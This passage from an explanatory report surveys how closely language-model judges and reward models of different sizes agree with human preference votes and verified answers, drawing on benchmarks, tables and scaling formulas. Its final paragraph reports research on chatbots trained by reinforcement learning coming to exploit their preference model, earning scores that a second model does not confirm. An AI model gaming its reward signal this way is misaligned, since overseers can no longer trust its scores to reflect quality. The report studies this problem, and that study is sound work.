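| GPT-4o | 77.3% | 90.6% | 68.6% | 79.5% |
| Grok-3 | 80.3% | 91.9% | 69.7% | 79.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 79.9% | 91.6% | 68.9% | 80.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.9% | 91.2% | 70.2% | 81.2% |

The MT-Bench rates are far above GPT-4's 66% and 85%, and the tie-free ones exceed the 89% maximum implied by a human-human agreement rate of 81%. Better judges couldn't exceed that maximum, so the test set must differ from the original. All four rates with ties are whole multiples of 1/304, and three of the four without ties are whole multiples of 1/285, which suggests the set has 304 comparisons, 19 of them ties. Ties would then be about 6% of the set, compared with roughly 21% of the students' votes, so the set probably favors clear-cut comparisons or uses majority votes.

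The Arena figures are lower than GPT-4's 87% with ties dropped and higher than its 64% with ties kept. Tang and colleagues cite a 2024 account of the Arena, when the site had stronger chatbots, so these rates don't measure progress since 2023 either. They do allow a comparison between judges on identical votes, and the four strong models are within 2 points of each other. Four general-purpose models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached only 63% to 67% on the same votes with ties dropped, at least 12 points below the strong models, so this time dropping ties did not hide the difference.

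*BayesJudge* (2026) used the MT-Bench votes to test how much a judge's verdict adds to a human vote. It took 303 comparisons with exactly two raters, hid one rater's vote and tried to predict it. The simplest method, which in effect copies the other rater's vote, was right 65.6% of the time, in line with the human-human agreement rates from 2023. A statistical model that combined the remaining vote with GPT-4o-mini's verdicts in both orders was right 71.3% of the time. GPT-4o-mini is a small, cheap model whose parameter count OpenAI has not published. The test covered only about 60 comparisons, so the gain is just a few more correct predictions.

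## Open-weight judges with published parameter counts

Open-weight models have published parameter counts, so researchers can calculate how much agreement a given increase in size buys, which they can't do for GPT-4 or Claude. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma each come in several sizes, and the sizes within one release share most of their training recipe. If a model with S₁ parameters reaches agreement A₁, and a larger one from the same family with S₂ parameters reaches A₂, then

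gain per doubling = (A₂ − A₁) / log₂(S₂ / S₁)

Going from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters is 3.1 doublings, so a rise in kappa from 0.70 to 0.81 is a gain of about 0.036 per doubling. For a choice between two responses without ties, that would be 1.8 percentage points of agreement per doubling.

Few studies that test open-weight judges of several sizes measure agreement with human preferences. More often, they compare the judges with human ratings of correctness or with answers the test's designers fixed in advance. Checking a fact against a reference is easier and less ambiguous than choosing between two decent replies, so the results on preferences, which are also the least encouraging, deserve the most weight.

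### The human judgments

*Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin, 2026) comes closest to testing how agreement with human preferences changes with size within a model family. Counterspeech means replies that challenge a hateful post. Experts had already scored such replies for relevance, coherence, aggressiveness and suitability. Alali and colleagues turned these scores into preference labels by counting the reply with the better score as the winner and equal scores as a tie. They then had 12 open-weight models, a smaller and a larger one from each of six families, judge pairs of replies by answering A, B or tie. The labels are an indirect measure of human preference, since no expert compared two replies side by side.

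*Judge's Verdict* tests 54 models and covers more sizes per family, but it measures agreement with human scores for correctness rather than preferences. Three experts compared each of 1,994 answers with a reference answer and scored it 0, 0.5 or 1. The judge models did the same, scoring each answer under two prompts that put the answer and the reference in different orders.

*Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) also used human scoring of correctness, on an even simpler task in which judges marked answers to 400 trivia questions "correct" or "incorrect". Thakur and colleagues chose trivia because people rarely disagree about it, so most errors can be attributed to the judge. They measured agreement with Scott's π, a statistic similar to kappa that estimates chance agreement from the pooled label frequencies of both raters.

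The table gives kappa for the first two datasets and π for trivia. The counterspeech rows cover coherence, the quality on which judges did best. They use two replies to the same post and a prompt without examples.

| Data and target | Family | Parameters (billions) | Agreement | Gain per doubling | Reference point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterspeech, preference from expert scores | Qwen 2.5 | 7, 72 | 0.192, 0.245 | +0.016 | Random labels: up to 0.065 |
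| Same | Llama 3.1 and 3.3 | 8, 70 | 0.078, 0.181 | +0.033 | Same |
| Same | OLMo 2 | 7, 32 | 0.159, 0.214 | +0.025 | Same |
| Same | Mixtral | 47, 141 | 0.207, 0.226 | +0.012 | Same |
| Same | Command R | 7, 104 | 0.185, 0.205 | +0.005 | Same |
| Same | Mistral | 7, 22 | 0.167, 0.017 | −0.091 | Same |
| Answers against a reference, correctness | Gemma 3 | 1, 12, 27 | 0.560, 0.686, 0.812 | +0.035, +0.108 | Human-human: 0.801 |
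| Same | Qwen 2.5 | 7, 32, 72 | 0.532, 0.753, 0.785 | +0.101, +0.027 | Same |
| Same | Qwen 3 (July 2025 versions) | 4, 30 | 0.749, 0.780 | +0.011 | Same |
| Same | Llama 3 | 8, 70 | 0.699, 0.811 | +0.036 | Same |
| Same | Llama 3.1 | 8, 70, 405 | 0.730, 0.798, 0.790 | +0.022, −0.003 | Same |
| Same | Mixtral | 47, 141 | 0.754, 0.813 | +0.037 | Same |
| Same | gpt-oss | 20, 120 | 0.765, 0.756 | −0.003 | Same |
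| Trivia, correctness | Llama 3 | 8, 70 | 0.59, about 0.88 | +0.093 | One person against the majority: 0.96 |

Mixtral, Qwen 3 30B and gpt-oss are mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters for each token. Mixtral's gain per doubling is the same for total and active parameters, because the larger version has three times as many of each. Qwen 3 30B has only about 3 billion active parameters, fewer than the 4-billion model it beat, so its gain per doubling makes sense only when measured by total parameters.

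### Preferences between replies to hate speech

The two Qwen 2.5 judges give the clearest comparison because they belong to the same release. Ten times as many parameters raised kappa from 0.192 to 0.245. The 95% interval for the larger model is 0.198 to 0.301, so the difference is probably real, but it is small. If the judges had used the three labels as often as the experts did, these kappas would correspond to agreement on about 49% and 53% of pairs. A judge that always answered "tie" would agree with the experts on 50% of pairs and have a kappa of zero.

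The other families are harder to interpret. The larger Llama comes from a later release than the smaller one, while the smaller Command R is four months newer than the larger. Mistral's 22-billion-parameter model did no better than random labels. It may have given nearly every pair the same answer, since it gave every reply the lowest possible score when Alali and colleagues had it rate them one at a time. That looks like a failure to use the scale and probably has little to do with parameter count.

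Across all six families, three prompts and four qualities, the larger model had the higher kappa in 46 of 72 comparisons. This is more than chance would produce (p = 0.003), although 18 of the 72 concern suitability, on which no judge beat random labels. When the two replies answered different posts, the larger model led more often, in 59 of 72 comparisons, but the kappas were even lower, at most 0.059 for coherence, and almost no judge could do the task.

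Changing the format improved agreement more than changing the model size. Alali and colleagues also had each judge score replies one at a time and derived the preference from the two scores, as they had done with the experts. Agreement rose from 0.192 to 0.305 for Qwen 2.5 7B and from 0.245 to 0.353 for the 72B version, so the small model using scores beat the large model using direct comparisons. Scoring is risky, however, because several judges gave every reply the same score, which makes every pair a tie.

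Larger judges agreed with one another much more than with the experts. On coherence, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 had an average kappa of 0.440 with the small models, 0.477 with the medium ones and 0.717 with the large ones, but 0.214 with the experts. If larger models converge on a standard of coherence that differs from the experts', adding parameters will increase judges' agreement with one another without increasing their agreement with people.

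The experts' scores could also be at fault. About 95% of replies scored 1 or 2 out of 5 for coherence, so most preference labels rest on a one-point difference that another expert might not have given. Alali and colleagues use only random and constant labels as baselines, not a second human's labels, so the highest attainable agreement on these pairs is unknown and could be quite low.

### Checking answers against a reference

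When people scored correctness, agreement rose with size among small models and then leveled off. In *Judge's Verdict*, Qwen 2.5's kappa rose by 0.221 between 7 and 32 billion parameters but only 0.032 between 32 and 72 billion. Llama 3.1's kappa rose by 0.068 between 8 and 70 billion and fell by 0.008 between 70 and 405 billion. With 1,994 items, the margin of error on each kappa is probably around 0.02, so the fall is too small to be meaningful, but another gain as large as the earlier one would have been visible.

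Gemma 3 is an exception to the pattern. Its agreement rose exactly as much from 12 to 27 billion parameters, a little over one doubling, as from 1 to 12 billion, about three and a half doublings. The 12-billion model seems to be the outlier, since Google's older Gemma 2 nearly matched it with 2 billion parameters (0.681 against 0.686).

*Judge's Verdict*, a paper by Nvidia researchers, places 27 of its 54 judges in a top tier, whose agreement with the experts was within or above the usual range between people. No open-weight model with fewer than 12 billion parameters is in that tier. Above that size, parameter count is a poor guide to a judge's rank. The paper concludes that size isn't the determining factor and that architecture and training matter more, which is true at the top of the ranking but misleading about the rest.

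The curve may also flatten because the best judges have little room left to improve. They score about 0.81, and human-human kappa is 0.801. Under the assumptions used earlier for two labels, the highest attainable kappa lies between the human-human kappa and its square root, which are 0.80 and 0.89 here. That range is only a rough guide because there are three labels here, but it suggests that the best judges are at most about 0.08 below the limit.

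On trivia questions, the best judge Thakur and colleagues tested was Llama 3 70B, which had a π of 88 on a 100-point scale, compared with 96 for humans. Llama 3 8B reached only 59, lower than the 64 reached by a simple rule that searched each answer for the reference string.

The plain agreement rate shows little of this gap because it includes agreement by chance. Llama 3 8B agreed with people on well over 80% of answers.

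The same two Llama 3 models gained 0.112 in *Judge's Verdict* and about 0.29 on trivia, although people were scoring correctness in both cases. The gain per doubling therefore depends on the model family, dataset and prompt. It can't be applied to another task, especially not to preferences, where the gains were smaller.

Small judges did better at ranking whole systems than at judging single answers. Thakur and colleagues had nine models answer the trivia questions, and Mistral 7B, with a π of 66, ranked them in almost the same order as people did (rank correlation 0.98). The text search did as well (0.99). Both make errors that affect all nine systems in similar ways, so the ranking changes little. AlpacaFarm's simulator likewise agreed with people on systems but disagreed on single pairs.

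### Newer small judges and older large ones

Parameter counts can mislead when models differ in age, as Alibaba's successive releases show. In *Judge's Verdict*, the updated Qwen 3 4B reached a kappa of 0.749, compared with 0.532 for Qwen 2.5 7B, which is a generation older and almost twice as large. The 4B model also nearly matched Qwen 2.5 32B (0.753), which is eight times its size.

Qwen3-32B agrees more with the human votes in MT-Bench than the older and larger Llama 3.1 70B does, which fits the same pattern. The two models also come from different developers, so the comparison can't separate the effect of a later release from that of Alibaba's methods.

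Later releases are not always better judges. In *Judge's Verdict*, the kappa of Llama's 70-billion-parameter models fell with each version, from 0.811 for Llama 3 to 0.798 for 3.1 and 0.786 for 3.3, though each drop is within the margin of error. Llama 4 Maverick, a far larger model from 2025, scored 0.712, below Llama 3.1 8B. On trivia, Mistral 7B was a better judge than the newer and slightly larger Llama 3 8B.

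Instruction tuning, which trains a text predictor to follow requests, can also change agreement without changing the parameter count. Nvidia built Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B by further training Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. The retrained model scored 0.756 as a judge, compared with 0.798 for Meta's version. At the rate Llama 3.1's score changes between 8 and 70 billion parameters, that drop is equivalent to halving the model's size about twice. Nvidia presumably trained Nemotron to write better answers, which doesn't necessarily improve its judging.

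These effects are largest in small models. Six judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters in *Judge's Verdict* range from 0.532 to 0.730, a spread of about 0.20, while six with 70 to 78 billion range from 0.756 to 0.811. Choosing a judge by parameter count alone is therefore much riskier among small models.

Quantization is a third rival explanation, after tuning and release date. It stores each parameter in fewer bits, often four or eight instead of sixteen, so that a large model fits in less memory, usually with some loss of accuracy. Researchers with limited hardware are more likely to quantize their largest judge than their smallest, which would flatten the measured curve even if agreement at full precision kept rising with size. Ruling this out would require running the same judge at full and reduced precision on the same pairs.

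Isolating the effect of size therefore requires models from one release, tuned the same way and stored at the same precision. The Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 series come closest, and they support the modest claim that agreement rises with parameter count up to somewhere between 30 and 70 billion when judges check correctness against a reference. On preferences, Qwen 2.5 has only two data points, with a gain of 0.016 per doubling in size, which is too little to locate a plateau.

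### Verified answers in RewardBench 2

Harder comparisons might show differences between large judges that easy ones don't. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2* as a harder replacement for RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models. According to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), the new test has 1,865 cases on factual accuracy, staying on topic, math, following precise instructions, safety and ties. Except for the ties, each case has one good response and three bad ones. The right choice depends on whether a response is correct or does what the user asked, so the test measures agreement with verified answers rather than with human preference.

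Models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on its predecessor, partly because judges must pick the best of four responses instead of the better of two. A judge that guesses is right 25% of the time instead of 50%. If a model ranks the good response above any single bad one 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it ranks the good response above all three bad ones in 0.9³ ≈ 73% of cases, a drop of 17 points. Real errors tend to occur on the same cases, so the format's true effect is smaller.

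*Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) tested 50 open-weight judges, from 360 million to 47 billion parameters, on pairs drawn from RewardBench 2 and seven other datasets. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 62.0% with each pair shown in one order and 68.4% after averaging over both orders. Mistral Small, with 24 billion parameters, reached 78.7% on a held-out part of RewardBench 2. The top judge was Skywork-Critic, an 8-billion-parameter model trained specifically to judge, which beat general-purpose models several times its size.

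Accuracy on this set is a doubtful measure of judgment. Mukherjee and Sitaram found that a classifier trained on labeled examples picked the right response 96% of the time using only the responses' lengths. A judge could therefore do well or badly depending on whether its length preference matches the labels.

Three of their other sets contain real human votes, and here the scores were lower:

| Human votes | Average of 50 judges, one order | Average of 50 judges, both orders | Best judge |
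|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 62.6% | 69.7% | Phi-4 (14 billion) |
| Chatbot Arena | 56.6% | 61.6% | Mistral Small (24 billion) |
| Anthropic's dialogue data | 55.1% | 58.2% | Qwen 2.5 32B |

The best judges were mid-sized. Mixtral, the largest of the 50 at 47 billion parameters, did not come first on any of the three tests. However, it dates from 2023, and luck plays some part in which of 50 closely matched judges comes first. Averaging over both response orders raised scores by 3 to 7 points, so position bias affects open-weight judges generally, as it did Google's smallest PaLM 2 labeler.

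Mukherjee and Sitaram also asked whether a judge that gives the wrong verdict lacks the necessary information or fails to use it. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the judge's internal activations, to predict the human label. Over all eight sets, using the probe raised agreement with the human labels from about 50% to 65% for the weakest quarter of judges, and the gap between them and the strongest quarter shrank from 17 points to 8. Much of the original gap therefore arises when judges turn their internal representations into a final answer.

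The probe helped far less on human votes. It was about 1 point more accurate than the order-averaged verdict on Arena votes, and less accurate on Anthropic's dialogue data. The big gains came on datasets where length or another surface feature predicts the label. A small judge that disagrees with Arena voters probably doesn't contain much unused information about what they like, or at least not much that a simple probe can find.

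Judges that do well on verified answers also may not do well in training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the best reward models, those with higher scores on the first RewardBench tended to produce worse chatbots when used for training. Malik and colleagues report that RewardBench 2 scores correlate highly with training results. Even so, a judge's RewardBench 2 score is evidence of its accuracy, and only indirect evidence of its agreement with people.

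### Consistent judges that track people poorly

A judge that gives the same verdict every time may look reliable to a developer who has no human labels. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, tested this with two judges that run on a single computer, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Nine people and both judges scored 300 answers on a scale from 0 to 100, and each judge scored every answer three times. The answers came from a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, so many were presumably poor.

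| Judge | Same score all three times | Correlation with human average | Average error | Average excess over human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 97.3% | 0.275 | 27.7 points | +23.0 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 92.3% | 0.340 | 18.6 points | +9.5 points |

The more consistent judge was further from the human scores. Both judges scored too generously, which accounts for most of Llama's average error of 28 points. Their difference in correlation is well within the margin of error, with 95% intervals of 0.145 to 0.405 for Llama and 0.178 to 0.491 for Qwen.

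The nine people's scores had an average pairwise correlation of 0.967, so noise in their ratings can't explain the judges' low correlations. Agreement this close is unusual when people rate open-ended answers on a 100-point scale. Perhaps GPT-2's answers were plainly good or plainly bad, which would mean the judges did poorly on an easy task.

A judge can be perfectly consistent because it gives every reply the same score, which leaves it with a kappa of zero. In the counterspeech study, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 22B and both Command R models scored replies one at a time and gave every reply a 1 in 47 of 48 setups. Tiwari's results concern scores instead of choices. The study also has no larger model from either family, so it doesn't show how much a 70-billion-parameter judge would have improved on 0.275. Tiwari ran both judges through Ollama, a program that usually supplies models compressed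 to about four bits per parameter, and compression may have reduced their accuracy.

### A fitted law for moral dilemmas

All the gains per doubling so far come from two or three data points per model family. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) fits a curve to 75 model configurations with 0.27 to 1,000 billion parameters. These include several versions of some models, with and without extended reasoning. The sizes of the GPT and Claude models are published estimates because the developers don't disclose parameter counts.

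The human data come from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected 40 million decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. The scenarios vary nine factors, such as age, the number of people and whether a pedestrian is crossing legally. For each factor, researchers estimate how much the chance of sparing someone changes when that factor changes and the others stay the same. This gives nine numbers for people as a group, h₁ to h₉. Takemoto ran each model on up to 10,000 such dilemmas, estimated the same nine numbers, m₁ to m₉, and measured the distance

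D = √( Σₖ (mₖ − hₖ)² )

The distance shrank as models grew, roughly as

D ∝ S^(−0.10)

where S is the number of parameters. Multiplying S by ten multiplies D by 10^(−0.10) ≈ 0.79, a cut of 21%. Doubling S cuts the distance by 7%, and halving the distance takes 2¹⁰, or about a thousand, times as many parameters. From the smallest model to the largest, a 3,700-fold increase, the formula predicts that the distance falls by 56%.

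The power law explained half of the variation (R² = 0.50). A logarithmic curve, in which each tenfold increase in size reduces the distance by a fixed amount instead of a fixed percentage, did almost as well (R² = 0.47). The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the power law predicts the logarithm of D and the logarithmic curve predicts D itself. The choice between them matters for extrapolation, because a logarithmic curve eventually reaches zero distance and a power law never does, but these data can't settle it.

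Takemoto also tried to separate the effect of size from those of other factors. A statistical model that allowed each family its own starting level and slope gave an exponent of 0.12, meaning that each tenfold increase in size cut the distance from people by 24%. Release date had no significant effect once size was included (p = 0.76). That seems to contradict the gap between Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, but 95% of the configurations date from 2024 or 2025, so a trend over time would be hard to detect. Models with extended reasoning were closer to people, especially the small ones. The exponent for these reasoning models was only about 0.06, so a tenfold increase in size cut their distance by 14%. Larger models also varied less around the curve, in line with the narrower spread among large judges in *Judge's Verdict*.

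The exponent can't be converted into an agreement rate, because the Moral Machine measures how strongly a group weighs each factor, not which of two responses a person prefers. A judge can even do better on one measure and worse on the other. If 70% of people would spare a pedestrian who crosses legally over one who doesn't, a judge that always spares the legal pedestrian agrees with a randomly chosen person 70% of the time, the highest rate possible. Its nine numbers would still be far from the human ones, because it always makes a choice that only 70% of people make. A judge that spared the legal pedestrian 70% of the time would be at zero distance on that factor but would agree with a randomly chosen person only 58% of the time.

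## Small judges trained on human preferences

Larger general-purpose models are mostly better at predicting what a particular group of raters will like, but a small model can learn those preferences from the raters' own votes. Lee and colleagues tested the smallest PaLM 2 model, XS, both ways on Reddit summaries. As a zero-shot labeler, XS agreed with the raters on 62.7% of pairs. A reward model built from XS and trained on human votes agreed on 79.3%, slightly more than the largest labeler, PaLM 2 L (78.0%). The labelers and the reward model judged different sets of pairs, so the gaps are approximate. The labelers probably had the easier set, which would make the true effect of training larger than 17 points.

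### Two ways to train a judge

A reward model reads a prompt x and a single response y and returns a number, r(x, y). It agrees with a rater when it gives the rater's choice the higher number. For each vote, call the preferred response y_w and the rejected one y_l. Training minimizes the average of

loss = −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

where σ again converts a difference in scores to a probability. If the preferred response scores one point higher, σ(1) is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the loss is 1.31, so training pushes the two scores apart in the right direction.

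The loss also lets a model learn from noisy votes without reproducing the noise. Suppose 84% of raters prefer response A to response B. The average loss over their votes is smallest when the model's probability for A is also 0.84, which corresponds to a score difference of log(0.84/0.16) ≈ 1.66. Most pairs have only one vote, but the model trains on thousands of similar pairs and can estimate how a group would split. It then gives the higher score to the response that most raters would probably prefer, so it can agree with raters more often than they agree with one another.

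Like a zero-shot judge, a generative judge reads the prompt and both responses and writes a verdict. Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the task, raises the probability of the verdict that people gave. A generative judge can call ties and compare the two responses directly, but it can also have a position bias, which a reward model avoids because it reads one response at a time.

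### PaLM 2 with and without human votes

Lee and colleagues trained all their reward models from PaLM 2 XS, using about 92,000 comparisons for summaries and over 40,000 for each kind of dialogue. One set learned from the human votes, and another from PaLM 2 L's labels for the same pairs. The table compares both sets with L's best agreement rate from prompting alone, with or without solved examples.

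| Task | PaLM 2 L, zero-shot or with examples | XS reward model, trained on L's labels | XS reward model, trained on human votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 78.0% | 74.2% | 79.3% |
| Helpful dialogue | 69.1% | 67.8% | 76.0% |
| Harmless dialogue | 72.1% | 69.7% | 72.1% |

L's rates come from samples of the training data, and the reward models' rates from held-out pairs. L's rate on summaries also benefited from a filter that kept only confident votes, and Lee and colleagues describe no such filter for the held-out pairs. Without the filter, L would probably lose several points, and the trained XS model would lead by more than the 1.3 points in the table.

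The dialogue data was unfiltered for both the reward models and the AI labelers, which makes those results easier to compare. After training on human votes, the smallest model agreed with human preferences 7 points more often than the largest on helpfulness and matched it on harmlessness. The held-out dialogue sets had at most about 1,300 pairs, so each reward model's agreement rate has a margin of error of at least 2 points.

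It isn't clear why human votes helped so much less on harmlessness. The solved examples in L's prompt may already have shown it most of what the crowdworkers wanted, since harmless dialogue was the only task where such examples helped L.

The quality of AI labels limits what a small model can learn from them. A reward model trained on XS's summary labels reached 66.4%, about 8 points below the one trained on L's labels. That is still higher than the 62.7% XS reached as a labeler, even though the held-out pairs were probably harder. One likely reason is that a reward model can't inherit XS's strong position bias.

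Adding L's labels to the human votes did not produce a better summarizer than using the human votes alone. Lee and colleagues trained a reward model on both and used it to train a summarizer. Evaluators preferred its summaries to the starting model's 71% of the time, compared with 74% for a summarizer trained with human votes only. The difference was not statistically significant.

### Gains from size and from votes

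The reward models of Stiennon and colleagues gained about 1.8 points of accuracy per doubling of the parameter count, and about 1.1 points per doubling of the number of votes. If the two effects simply add up, going from S₁ to S₂ parameters and from N₁ to N₂ votes gives

gain in accuracy ≈ 1.8 · log₂(S₂/S₁) + 1.1 · log₂(N₂/N₁)

The models ranged from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, which is 6.3 doublings, or about 11 points of agreement with human preferences. Doubling the model's size raises agreement about as much as tripling the number of human votes, so getting the same gain from votes alone would take more than a thousand times as many. For a developer who pays for votes but can download a larger model for free, the larger model is usually cheaper than more votes, even though it costs more to run.

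Anthropic's preference models ranged from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, about 12 doublings. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* found that accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the parameter count and with the logarithm of the number of votes, apart from some irregularities. Anthropic found no clear plateau, but this trend can't continue indefinitely. On the Reddit summaries, for example, individual votes are so noisy that no judge could match more than about 83% of them.

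The gain from extra votes is less dependable than the gain from size. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) notes that the estimate of 1.1 points per doubling comes from a dataset of up to 65,000 examples, while another group still saw improvement at 2.9 million. It also reports that when reward models were trained on increasing portions of four datasets with 30,000 to 200,000 examples, the benefit depended on the dataset. *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) found that more votes and more varied votes both improved reward models, but that using a larger reward model to train a chatbot brought only modest gains.

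### Judges tuned to name a winner

The MT-Bench paper also tested fine-tuning, using Vicuna-13B, a 13-billion-parameter chatbot. Before fine-tuning, it was the least consistent of the paper's judges and gave an unreadable verdict on 22.5% to 78.8% of questions, depending on the prompt.

The researchers trained the model on 20,000 votes from Chatbot Arena. They had it choose one of three classes (first answer, second answer or tie) instead of writing a verdict, which eliminated unreadable verdicts. The share of cases in which it gave the same verdict after the two answers were swapped rose from at most 16.2% to 65.0%, the same as GPT-4's. They then tested it on the same 3,000 Arena votes as the other judges.

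| Judge | Agreement with Arena voters, ties kept | Agreement, ties dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B, trained on votes | 56.8% | 85.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 54% | 83% |
| Claude-v1 | 53% | 84% |
| GPT-4 | 64% | 87% |

After training, a small open model agreed with human preferences more often than GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1, whose sizes are undisclosed. Its gap with GPT-4 depends on how ties are treated, as it did for those two judges. The gap is 1.5 points with ties dropped and about 7 with ties kept, and the larger figure is probably closer to the real difference in judgment. The test also favors the trained judge, because its training votes and the test votes came from the same website in the site's first month and covered many of the same chatbots.

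Many later judges were trained on another model's output instead of human preferences. PandaLM (7 billion parameters), JudgeLM (7, 13 and 33 billion) and Prometheus 2 (7 and 47 billion) all used verdicts or feedback from OpenAI models, which are far cheaper than human votes. JudgeLM's best-known results measure agreement with GPT-4, whose verdicts it was trained on. But Kim and colleagues tested judges on MT-Bench's human votes when they built Prometheus 2.

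Agreement with a teacher puts only loose limits on agreement with people. Suppose there are no ties, a judge matches GPT-4 on a share g of pairs, and GPT-4 matches human votes on a share t. The judge differs from GPT-4 on 1 − g of the pairs. In the best case it is right on all of those, and in the worst case it is wrong on all of them, so its agreement with people, A, satisfies

t − (1 − g) ≤ A ≤ t + (1 − g)

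Take g = 90%, and t = 67%, which is about what GPT-4 reached on the AlpacaEval pairs. The judge could then agree with people on anywhere from 57% to 77% of pairs. If its departures from GPT-4 have nothing to do with what people prefer, the rate is

g · t + (1 − g)(1 − t) = 0.603 + 0.033 ≈ 64%

Under the same assumption, a judge that matched GPT-4 on only 80% of pairs would agree with people on 60%. A larger judge could gain 10 points of agreement with GPT-4 but only 3 or 4 with human raters. If such a judge's agreement with GPT-4 rises steeply with size, that mostly shows how well larger models copy GPT-4.

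### An 8-billion-parameter judge of advertisements

*LLMAdBench* compares a small trained judge with much newer zero-shot ones. Each of its 258 conversations has one chatbot answer and one matching advertisement, which can appear before, early in, late in or after the answer. Raters compared two versions that differed in the ad's position and answered six questions, such as which version reads more naturally and which they preferred overall, with ties allowed. They judged every pair twice, once with the ad marked "Sponsored" and once without, for a total of 18,576 judgments.

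The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, on 80% of the conversations. They used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of a chosen output relative to a rejected one. If a rater picked version A, the verdict "A" was the chosen output, and "B" and "tie" were the rejected ones. They included every pair in both orders. The table gives agreement on the remaining conversations with ties kept, so random guessing would score 33%.

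| Judge | Ad marked as sponsored | Ad not marked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 40.3% | 36.5% |
| Eight zero-shot judges, lowest to highest | 44.0% to 48.1% | 46.2% to 50.3% |
| Majority vote of the eight | 47.9% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 50.5% | 55.8% |

The eight zero-shot judges include OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their developers have not published their sizes, but they are presumably many times larger than Qwen3-8B. Pooling all eight judges was barely better than using the best one alone, probably because they tend to make the same mistakes. Seven of the eight rated ads at the end of the answer highest whether or not the ad was marked, while people preferred an unmarked ad late in the answer.

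The 2.7-point gap between the trained judge and the majority vote on marked ads is less certain than the reported p = 0.004 suggests, because the test set contains only about 52 conversations and the significance test treats thousands of verdicts on them as independent. The 5.3-point gap on unmarked ads is more convincing.

Much of the improvement came from learning how raters use the three answers. Before training, Qwen3-8B had a strong position bias. With marked ads, it matched 78% of the votes for the version shown second but only 20% of the votes for the version shown first. After training, it matched 67% and 49%, respectively.

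Ties mattered even more in the comparison with GPT-5.4. *LLMAdBench* lists how often each judge matched human votes for A, for B and for a tie. These figures and the overall rates imply that people called a tie on about 20% of the test items with marked ads and 17% of those with unmarked ads. The next table separates these ties from the items where a person picked a winner.

| Judge | Marked, human named a winner | Marked, human called a tie | Not marked, human named a winner | Not marked, human called a tie |
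|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B after training | 58% | 21% | 56% | 53% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59% | 4% | 60% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54% | 20% | 52% | 32% |

GPT-5.4 almost never called a tie. On items where a person named a winner, it matched that person slightly more often than the trained judge did, so the trained judge's whole lead over it comes from ties. That doesn't prove GPT-5.4 is better at picking winners, because a judge that calls ties gives up some chances to name the right winner. Claude Opus 4.6 matched human ties about as often as the trained judge when ads were marked, but trailed it by 4 points on items with a winner.

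On which version the rater preferred overall, the question closest to an ordinary preference label, the trained judge's agreement was 53.6% with marked ads, below GPT-5.4's 55.1%. With unmarked ads it was 59.1%, above the 55.3% of the best zero-shot judge, Kimi K3. The trained judge gained most on a question about perception, which ad is easier to notice, where its agreement on unmarked ads rose from 32% to 70%.

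The highest attainable agreement on this benchmark is unknown. *LLMAdBench* shows that two random halves of the conversations give nearly the same average ranking of the four ad positions, but that comparison doesn't measure how often two people agree on a single pair.

### New prompts and new raters

A trained judge learns the habits of the people who labeled its data, so it may lose some of its advantage when judging for other people. OpenAI's InstructGPT reward models were about 3 percentage points less accurate at predicting the preferences of new labelers than those of the labelers who supplied their training data. The loss was small, but OpenAI hired both groups through the same vendors and gave them the same kind of task. *LLMAdBench* tested its judge on new conversations but kept the same task and pool of raters, so its result doesn't show how well the judge would agree with other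 people.

Reward models' agreement with human raters may fall only slightly on new material if the task stays the same. Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models on summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on summaries of news articles. The 1.3-billion-parameter model agreed with raters on 62.4% of pairs and the 6.7-billion-parameter model on 66.5%. This gain of about 1.7 points per doubling of model size was almost the same as on Reddit posts. The larger model roughly matched the 66.9% rate at which raters agreed with each other, but agreement as high as 79% may be attainable.

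Accuracy falls far more when the raters are asked to value something different. Anthropic's preference models trained only on helpfulness scored much worse than chance on harmlessness, and vice versa. This makes sense for a request such as help with planning a bank robbery, where the more helpful reply is usually also the more harmful one. Training on a mixture of both kinds of data solved the problem. Larger preference models did better on both kinds at once, and their accuracy depended less on the proportions of the mixture.

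A small change to the task can shift people's preferences. In *LLMAdBench*, raters liked unmarked ads best late in the answer but preferred ads marked "Sponsored" at the end. A judge trained only on unmarked ads would probably get the preferred position of marked ads wrong.

More training data doesn't reliably prevent this. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* tested its reward models on RewardBench, which includes material unlike their training data, and found that adding more examples from the same training dataset often didn't improve accuracy and sometimes lowered it.

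Reinforcement learning creates a similar problem without any change of task, because the chatbot starts to write responses unlike the ones that people voted on. Anthropic measured this by splitting its data in half and training a separate preference model on each half. It then trained a chatbot with one model and checked the scores with the other. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used for training gave higher scores than the other. Larger preference models were more robust to this problem than smaller ones, an advantage that agreement on ordinary held-out pairs doesn't measure.

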